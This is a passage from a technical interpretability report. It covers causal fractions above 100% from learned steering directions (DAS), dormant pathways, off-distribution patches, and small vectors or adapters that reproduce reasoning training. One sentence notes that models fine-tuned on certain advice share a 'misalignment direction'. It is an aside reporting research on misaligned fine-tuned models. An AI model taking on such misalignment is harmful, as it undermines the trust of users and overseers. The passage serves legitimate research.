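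Forecasts of this kind cover only behaviors for which someone has built a probe, and direct tests can likewise miss effects on tasks they leave out. Raj chose steering strengths intended to lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three standard benchmarks. Those settings reduced accuracy on grade-school math, which was not one of the three, by an average of 10 points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

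## Patched subspaces that seem to explain more than the whole state

Researchers can find a direction by training it on the model's output, rather than taking it from a probe or a difference of means. They patch along the direction repeatedly, adjusting it until the patch has the effect they want. Patching along directions found this way often changes behavior more than patching the entire activation at the same site, which gives these directions causal fractions above 100%.

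### Distributed alignment search

The best-known method for learning such directions is distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. If the network stores one of the algorithm's intermediate variables in some subspace, patching that subspace from another input should change the network's output in the same way that changing the variable changes the algorithm's output.

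One of their examples is a small network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. On inputs (0, 1) the units are (−0.34, 0.94), and on (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first unit's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". It would have changed to "true" if the first unit stored the first input. Undoing the rotation gives two directions that each store one input, and patching along the direction for the first input changes the answer to "true".

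DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the model on a base input and a source input, rotate both activations, and replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source.
3. Rotate back, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, usually with a cross-entropy loss.
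4. Adjust the rotation to lower the loss, leaving the model's weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn k as well. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), researchers then take a low loss as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

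Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. Using DAS, they found a subspace that scored 100% for the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the subspace stored the identities of the two words rather than their relation.

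### A direction through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patched direction can also produce the right output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a linear network that copies its input. An input x gives the three hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

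The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The unit h₂ would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
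| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along the direction halfway between them works as well as patching h₃. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The difference comes from h₁, but the patch puts half of it into h₂. This sets h₂ to 2, which no input ever does, and moves the output by 4.

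Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used the name-picking task described earlier, in which the model finishes a sentence about two people with the name that appears only once. The known circuit for this task tracks which name came first, and the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to it. The researchers trained one DAS direction for name position in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction means the model no longer prefers either name on average, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong one.

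| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

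The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions, but the matrix applied to it has 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the space is disconnected, meaning that changes there do not affect the MLP's output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned MLP direction took away most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual direction kept most of its effect when the part that does not affect the name-copying heads was removed. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads were most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept the residual direction as faithful to the model's computation. But patching it also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, with a causal fraction of 140.7/123.6, or 114%.

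The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two subspaces for name position whose effects normally cancel, and that patching one of them stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect to find one in almost any MLP that lies between two components exchanging information through the residual stream.

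Dormant pathways could also explain why a rank-one change to an MLP's weights can make a model state a new fact even when the edited layer does not seem to store the original fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers of GPT2-XL, such an edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction, which can work through a dormant pathway.

### Whether such effects are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, a group that includes the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that these effects are facts about how a network represents information, and they would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

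They also criticized the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. In the three-unit network, they applied it to h₃, which carries the signal. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

However, this result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov's implementation rescales it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write that it makes the discrepancy larger. The dormant direction also passes the test after rescaling, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. Without rescaling, the dormant direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ only 20%. So neither version of the test singles out h₃ in this network. Makelov and colleagues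 call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden units can make the two directions swap roles. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which they treat as separate components.

The two groups got similar results on GPT-2 but interpret them differently. Wu and colleagues consider switching 4% of answers a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of the original sentences right. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a reduction of about half is substantial for one component, because three such components would reliably switch the answer.

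The reply's objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. There, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to produce the other fact's answer and would probably fail on new facts. This objection does not apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates. Geiger is a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

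### Why a part can exceed the whole

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz gave a more general account, which covers the residual direction as well as the disputed MLP direction. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, PΔ the part that a method patches, and w the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. If Δ is small enough for the output to respond linearly, then

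w·Δ = w·PΔ + w·(Δ − PΔ)

The effect of patching the whole state is therefore the sum of the effects of patching two perpendicular parts. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other part moves the output in the opposite direction. For example, if the parts have effects of +3 and −2, the whole has an effect of +1, and the parts' causal fractions are 300% and −200%.

We can check this in the three-unit network, which is exactly linear. The full difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), which moves the output by 4. Patching along Makelov's dormant direction also moves the output by 4, and the rest of the difference moves it by 0, so this direction only matches the effect of the whole. The direction halfway by angle between the difference and the gradient (0, 2, 1) exceeds it. Patching along that direction adds about (2.0, 2.5, 3.3), which moves the output by 8.3. The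 rest of the difference, (2.0, −2.5, 0.7), moves it by −4.3.

Changing the input leaves h₂ at zero, so whatever one part of the difference adds to h₂, the other part has to subtract. This cancellation, not a mechanism that opposes the signal, produces the negative effect here.

When all input pairs share one gradient direction, the largest effect of any single direction depends on the angle θ between the average activation change and that gradient:

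largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when the change and the gradient point the same way, 1.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, and 3.4 at 80 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the last layer's final position, on tasks with two fixed answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, and at that angle only about 3% of the change's squared length lies along the gradient. When the output responds to less of the change, patching a learned direction can exceed the effect of patching the whole state by more.

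### Changing only the training objective

Whether a method finds subspaces with larger effects than the whole state depends on what it optimizes. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the patched model assigns more probability to the target answer, so minimizing it favors directions with larger effects, even when those effects already exceed the whole-state effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last layer's final position, where patching the whole state gives exactly the total effect T of changing the input.

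One of their tasks paired movie reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" with versions containing words like "vile" and "hated". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single DAS direction moved the answer from "great" toward "terrible" by 2.98 T. To first order, the rest of the activation difference must therefore move it back by about 2 T.

Across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained from the same starting directions with a squared-error loss, which penalizes effects above or below T, and the results were typically within 3% of T. They changed only the loss, so most of the excess must come from using cross-entropy.

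Overfitting to the training pairs does not explain the excess either, since the excess persisted on new prompts for the name task and for a set of factual tasks. It often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or template, so a learned direction may not work as well on those sentences.

### Effects where patching the whole state does nothing

Before the last layer, a single site usually carries only part of the information that distinguishes two inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 (90%) of them.

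At 4,300 sites, patching the learned direction had a significant positive effect but patching the whole state did not, even in combination with one other region of the same layer. The median effect of the learned direction at these sites was only 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T. The table gives examples from the movie-review task, as multiples of T.

| Site | Whole-state patching | DAS direction | DAS direction with attention frozen |
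|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Final position, last layer | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The last column shows the effect with every later attention pattern held at its value from the unpatched run. This removed almost all of the excess at "cherished". Patching the learned direction had made the last word attend more to that position, which copying the whole activation did not do. Across the sites where only DAS had an effect, freezing attention removed 75% of that effect. Freezing changed nothing at the final position, because the model's answer is taken from there.

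Aiming the squared-error loss at T still left an excess at these earlier sites, because it trained the direction to produce the full change in the answer even where the site contributes little of it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead aimed the loss at the site's own whole-state effect, the learned effects were close to that value. This confirms that the size of a learned effect follows the target. It also means that a match with whole-state patching isn't independent evidence if the direction was trained to produce it.

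### A benchmark that ranked methods by effect size

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks seven methods for locating grammatical information by how far their patches move a model's choice between two words. DAS had the highest median score, two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the base and source token positions in swapped order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. With the order corrected, probes and differences of means rose to about the level of whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS stayed above it.

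They then rebuilt the benchmark's maps and looked at the sites where DAS scored best. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching at those same sites, and this gap accounted for almost all of its lead, so the lead does not show that DAS found better sites. CausalGym had suggested that DAS might gain from access to the model's outputs, and it also scored each method relative to a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

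Not every published score above 100% is reliably above 100%. Tigges and colleagues reported that a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% when patched at every position of a layer, where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

Counting correct answers instead of measuring logits can hide the fact that patching a subspace has a larger effect than patching the whole state. If patching the whole state already switches every answer, patching a direction with three times the effect on the logits gives the same accuracy.

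### Patches that leave the natural distribution

Patching h₂ to 2 in the three-unit network creates a state that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of departure is common. In its experiments, mean-difference patching, sparse-autoencoder reconstruction and the version of DAS that learns k all moved activations measurably away from the natural distribution.

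Some departures are harmless. The activation may have moved in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, or the patch may have changed only the size of a quantity when the model uses only its sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim. A change that cancels out in a layer's output doesn't affect a claim about that output, but it can invalidate a claim about the individual units inside the layer.

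Other departures activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. In a small constructed network, activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it outputs zero for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network switches its answer to class A only because of this unit, which no class-A input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had worked as intended.

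Such a patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the same patch gives class A when a separate context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, it gives class C, which normally requires a context value above 1. Testing the patch only at context values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

Limiting the size of an edit does not rule out these problems, because patching along one direction never moves an activation further than patching the whole state does, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note. Grant and colleagues instead added a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In synthetic tests,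 training on this kind of term alone produced directions that transferred better to held-out classes. The term does not guarantee that a patch avoids silent pathways, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which departures from natural activations are harmful.

### What a causal fraction above one means

A causal fraction of 300% can't be the share of a behavior that a direction explains. If the reference is whole-state patching at the same site, the rest of the activation difference must have an effect of about −200%, as long as the linear approximation holds. We can't tell why from the fraction alone. The input might change two features that the model really uses and that push the answer in opposite directions. Or, as with h₂, the opposing parts might exist only because of how the method split the difference.

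Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one case of the first explanation. CausalGym's number-agreement pairs change the subject noun as well as whether it is singular or plural, so the change of noun might have offset the effect of the change in number. When they built pairs that changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was 1.20 to 2.14 T, about the same as before.

When effects are measured as a share of the total effect T, even patching the whole state can exceed 100% if the patch covers only some token positions, because it then mixes activations from two inputs. In Pythia-410m, patching the whole state at a review's adjective and verb moved the answer by 120% to 122% of T at two layers. This patch used no trained direction, so the training objective cannot have caused the excess.

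A fraction of 100% or less does not prove that the model uses a direction, since the dormant direction in the three-unit network scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check that reports whole-state patching beside every learned effect, but the check compares only the sizes of the effects. To show that a direction carries the signal, researchers also need evidence about which components write to it and read from it, such as Makelov and colleagues gathered for the residual direction in GPT-2.

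## Cases where low-dimensional structure does carry the behavior

A causal fraction is easier to trust when researchers choose the subspace without looking at the model's output and compare its effect with that of replacing the whole activation. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, did both. (They are not the group that studied refusal subspaces.)

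### The highest-variance directions of a tabular model

TabPFN 2.5 is a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. It receives example rows with their answers, called the context, and predicts the answers for new rows without further training. It has 24 layers and 192-dimensional activations.

Sharma and colleagues ran the model on the same new rows with two different contexts, A and B. They ranked the principal components of the activations by variance alone, copied the top 64 from the B run into the A run, and measured how far the predictions moved:

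causal effect = 1 − (mean squared gap between patched and B predictions) / (mean squared gap between A and B predictions)

Even replacing the whole activation gave scores of only 0.58 to 0.94, because the model rescales its output using statistics of the answers in A. Each score was therefore divided by the full-replacement score for the same pair of contexts. The table covers eight pairs of real datasets and a control pair with shuffled answers.

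| What they patched | Layer 12 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 highest-variance directions | 59–95% | 77–96% |
| 64 random directions | 6–35% | 13–39% |

The 59% comes from the widest dataset, which has 499 input columns. Every other pair reached at least 85% at layer 12, where the 64 lowest-variance directions transferred at most 2%. So in this model, variance is a good guide to behavioral effect.

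However, 64 directions are a third of the space, and the squared error makes partial transfers look more complete than they are. A patch that moves every prediction halfway from A to B leaves a quarter of the squared gap, so it scores 0.75.

The test on real tables shows which directions carry information from the context, but not what they represent. To study what directions represent, Sharma and colleagues used sine waves as contexts in a smaller model trained only on data generated by decision trees. They ranked the model's principal components by how well each tracked the wave's frequency. Patching the top 16 of 192 had a causal effect of 0.68 (not divided by the effect of full replacement), compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions and 0.01 for the 16 components that tracked frequency least.

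### Removing a tendency to ask questions

Llama 3.3 70B often asks a clarifying question instead of answering when a request is slightly inappropriate, such as a request for the wrong tone in an ordinary situation. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the source of this report's first example of an ablation fraction, reports that the model did this on 42 of 100 such prompts.

Using 50 of the prompts, the study took the average layer-40 activation on prompts where the model asked a question and subtracted the average on prompts it answered. It removed the resulting direction at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other 50 prompts, then swapped the two halves and repeated the test.

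| Test | Questions before | After removing the direction | After removing a random direction | Causal fraction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 57% | 24–76% |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 78% | 53–90% |

The intervals follow from how many prompts changed category. In the first test, 14 prompts stopped producing a question and 2 started. The standard error of the logarithm of after/before is approximately

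√(number changed / (before × after)) = √(16 / (21 × 9)) ≈ 0.29

In the second test, 18 prompts stopped producing the behavior and none started. The intervals overlap widely, so the two tests don't conflict. Together they give a fraction of 68%, with an interval of about 50% to 80%. The direction clearly matters, but 100 prompts are too few to tell whether it accounts for half of the behavior or four fifths.

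Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers, so the edit was strong enough to affect the model, but it didn't change how often the model asked questions. However, each test used only one random direction, and the experience with vision-language models shows that using just one can give misleading results.

As steering along the direction went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the share of questions rose steadily from 0% to 86%, with 40% at no steering. The strongest steering vectors were about as long as a typical activation. The directions from the two halves were similar, with a cosine of 0.82. Directions fitted by ridge regression separated new prompts no better on average, and the cosine between them was only 0.29. With so few examples, the difference of means was more stable.

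### Steering along a curve

A low-dimensional structure can be a curve rather than a straight line. Steering from Monday to Thursday along a straight line cuts across the interior of the weekday circle mentioned earlier. If the seven days are evenly spaced, these two are 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the line between them is 22% of the radius from the center (cos 77° ≈ 0.22). That point is not close to any day, and ordinary prompts do not produce activations there.

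Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering a model along a curve with steering it along a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the layer-28 activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages. To steer, they replaced the model's activation with successive points on either the curve or the straight line between the same two endpoints.

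Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any expected answer.

To quantify the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's output distributions on unedited runs. They then averaged the distance from each steered output distribution to the nearest point on this curve. For two distributions p and q, the distance is −log Σ√(p_i q_i), which is zero when p and q are identical. They also tested whether answers farther apart in activation space have more different output distributions. The last two columns give the correlation between the two kinds of distance.

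| Task | Output distance, straight path | Output distance, curved path | Correlation, straight distances | Correlation, distances along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

The curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs on average. This is partly by design, because a curved path passes through the average activations for the answers in between, where one would expect natural outputs. Both paths end at the same activation, so the comparison concerns what the model does along the way, and the figures are not causal fractions.

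Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the output along its natural curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did. On three tasks the fit had an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line, and for ages it was 0.47, compared with 0.24. But they searched only the first 32 principal components, so they could not have found a route to the same outputs through low-variance directions, such as those that make up the J-space part of a concept in Claude.

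The method also worked in two dimensions. When the model learned an arbitrary 5 × 5 grid of words from a prompt, moving along one axis of the fitted surface changed the position on that axis and left the position on the other nearly unchanged. In all these language tasks, the answer is a point on the structure, and the researchers knew the order of the points in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested the method on behaviors such as refusal or sycophancy, which have no obvious order and take more than one token to express.

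### Vectors that reproduce reasoning training

Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model's reasoning by having it write solutions and rewarding the correct ones. Normally this changes all the weights. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the weights and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream for every input. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. When they trained and tested on the same set, the vectors recovered 80% to 116% of the gain from full RL training.

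These shares depend heavily on the starting score. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 0.63% on the GSM8K problems before training, but an answer counted only if it appeared in a particular format. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.9% for the same model with a different prompt and a language model as grader. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from better formatting. If the starting score were 51.9%, the vectors' share for this model would fall from 94% to roughly 81%.

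In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six math benchmarks. The untrained model scored 14.3 when it sampled each token according to its probabilities, and 24.8 when it always chose the most likely token. The trained versions all sampled their tokens.

| What they trained | Score | Share of full gain, from 14.3 | Share of full gain, from 24.8 |
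|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 43.8 | 100% | 100% |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 97% | 95% |
| One vector at the best layer | 40.1 | 87% | 81% |
| One vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 51% | 24% |

The first baseline is the matched one, but the second shows how much of the improvement requires no training. A single well-placed vector recovers most of the gain over either baseline.

The last-layer vector works mainly by making solutions begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. Vectors at earlier layers do more than this, but they don't all produce the same "reasoning direction". Their effects spread out through the network and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers.

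### Small adapters and what they leave out

Low-rank adapters give similar results. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. A rank-one adapter recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on the AIME competition, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The AIME figure is very uncertain because it compares a gain of 8 problems with a gain of 11.

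"Rank one" describes the adapter's change to each weight matrix separately. The adapter changes seven matrices in every layer, and its state at each token is 448 numbers. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model with the adapter's individual directions, but the results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects required pushes more than 50 times the normal size, and the model then tended to backtrack, writing words such as "Wait".

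The number of trained parameters is an even less direct measure of dimension. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters. But a single trained parameter that multiplies a fixed matrix can change activations in every dimension, so training 13 parameters does not limit the change to 13 dimensions.

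These studies show that a small change is enough for most of the improvement, but not that full training makes the same change, because they trained the vectors or adapters separately. Two other studies start from a model already trained with RL. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to imitate such a model. On MATH-500, a rank-8 adapter scored 48.7% and a rank-32 adapter 49.5%, up from 23.3% for the original model. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the rank-one part of the weight change from RL and reports that this recovered the trained model's preferences at key tokens in its reasoning.

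### Knowing when to apply a vector

Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and its reasoning version from interpretable parts. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a new steering vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, rather than using the autoencoder's decoder directions, which explain variance.

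Both models ran together during generation. Where their predictions differed, the autoencoder assigned the reasoning model's activation to a category, and the corresponding vector steered the base model. For models trained with RL, this recovered about 76% of the improvement in math accuracy while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained to imitate another model's solutions, it recovered about 11% of the improvement.

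Controls on two of the RL-trained models showed that the vectors and their timing both mattered:

| Version | Share recovered, 1.5-billion model | Share recovered, 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | about 77% | about 77% |
| Random category at each step | 20–28% | 20–28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% | −13% |
| Random token positions | −8% | 28% |

(The study gives the random-category result as a range for the two models.)

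The vectors are only part of the explanation, because the method still relies on the full reasoning model to determine when to use them, and that part of the training remains unexplained. Recovery also fell on harder problems, from 94% on GSM8K to 60% on MATH500 for the 32-billion-parameter RL model.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) also found that adding a direction computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but did not make the base model backtrack. The direction existed before the reasoning training, and that training changed how the rest of the network responds to it.

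Differences in method may explain why recovery was low for imitation-trained models here but 73% to 90% for Ward and colleagues, who also trained on another model's solutions. Ward's adapter had 448 components and its contribution depends on its input, while Venhoff and colleagues used at most 15 vectors. They also acknowledge that their method of training the vectors may have worked poorly for imitation-trained models.

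### Trained vectors compared with average changes

Image generators provide the clearest comparison between a vector chosen for its effect and one that summarizes how training changed the activations. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026), Meral, Oktay and colleagues studied six image models that RL had improved. They froze each original model and fitted constant vectors, the same for every prompt and image position, to make its output match the RL-trained model's. These vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the gain in reward. Adding the average activation changes at the same places recovered only 12% to 79%.

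For two skills, Meral and colleagues examined why the averages did worse than the fitted vectors. On a measure of human preference, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short, and rescaling it recovered most of the difference. On writing requested text inside an image, the average had the wrong direction, and the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to it kept 96% of their gain. An analyst who looked only at the average change would have concluded that constant vectors explain about a fifth of this improvement, but fitted constant vectors can reproduce 94% of it.

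A constant vector can help the frozen model write different words in different images because the model combines the vector with the prompt. In one model, most of the gain disappeared when the image positions used the original model's text representations instead of the steered ones. The same substitution removed about three quarters of the RL-trained model's gain, which suggests the vectors and RL work through the same route.

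The vectors did less well after supervised training taught a model to draw a person it didn't know, recovering 68% to 83% of the gain. An adapter of the same size recovered more. Venhoff and Morris likewise found that small changes reproduce the effects of RL more easily than those of supervised training. A plausible reason is that RL rewards outputs the model can already produce, while supervised examples can teach it something new.

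### Conditions the successes share

The successful tests all had narrow outcomes: numerical predictions, a choice between asking and answering, the next word in an ordered list, or a score on a well-defined task. These results may not extend even to closely related data. For example, models trained on different kinds of advice shared a misalignment direction, but models trained on code did not share it.

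The researchers chose the structures in different ways, but most tested them on held-out data. Ranking by variance worked for TabPFN, and a difference of means worked for clarifying questions. For reasoning and image generation, training the vectors on the model's output worked best. Such training can find directions that the original model doesn't use, so testing on new problems is especially important in these cases.

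The tabular, question-asking and reasoning-category experiments also all used random controls of the same size. These controls show that editing the chosen directions matters more than an arbitrary edit, but they don't determine what a causal fraction is measured against. Only the tabular study divided its effects by the effect of replacing the whole activation. The question-asking study compared its effects with losing the behavior completely, and the RL studies compared theirs with the gain of a fully trained model, so 80% means something different in each.

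## Why variance and behavioral effect come apart

A small change Δ in an activation changes an output y by approximately

Δy ≈ w·Δ = Σ_i w_i Δ_i

where w is the output's gradient, or its sensitivity to each coordinate. If the coordinates vary independently with variances σ_i², coordinate i contributes w_i²σ_i² to the variance of the output. A coordinate's share of the activation variance therefore matches its share of the effect only if the output is about equally sensitive to all coordinates. In the earlier example, x₁ had 99 times the variance of x₂, but x₂ needed only about ten times the sensitivity (√99) to contribute as much. It had 100 times the sensitivity.

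### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A single gradient cannot describe a language model's sensitivity, because the model outputs a probability for every token. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) choose a set of tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and ask how much a small push v raises their total probability.

The push changes the logits by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. A token's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the average, and the rise is proportional to the probability it already has. Adding up these changes over the concept's tokens gives a covariance, which is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

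change in concept probability ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Here r is 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, and the subscript p means each token counts in proportion to its current probability.

| Factor | Formula | When it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | σ_p(Jv) | The push barely changes the logits, or changes them all equally |
| Responsiveness | σ_p(r) | The concept's tokens have almost no probability, or already have nearly all of it |
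| Alignment | Corr_p(r, Jv) | The push mostly favors unrelated tokens (if negative, it suppresses the concept) |

Responsiveness depends on the total probability q of the concept's tokens, not on the direction. It equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50%, about 0.1 when q is 1%, and 0.01 when q is 0.01%. The same push can therefore have a large effect in one sentence and almost none in another. At steering strengths that kept the text fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely received about 94.5% of the added probability. Random directions gave a similar result, so this limit comes mainly from the context.

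Shafran and Geva measured the three factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed activations along difference-of-means directions and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could make the push suppress the concept. Some of this pattern follows from the formula, which multiplies the factors. But the formula covers only very small pushes, and in the experiment the pattern also held for larger ones.

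Alignment varies greatly with context. In most of the models, the direction that would raise a concept's probability most in one context had a cosine below 0.2 with the best direction for the same concept in another context. A direction borrowed from another context kept less than 10% of the best direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. This plausibly explains why steering vectors that work on average fail or reverse on many individual inputs.

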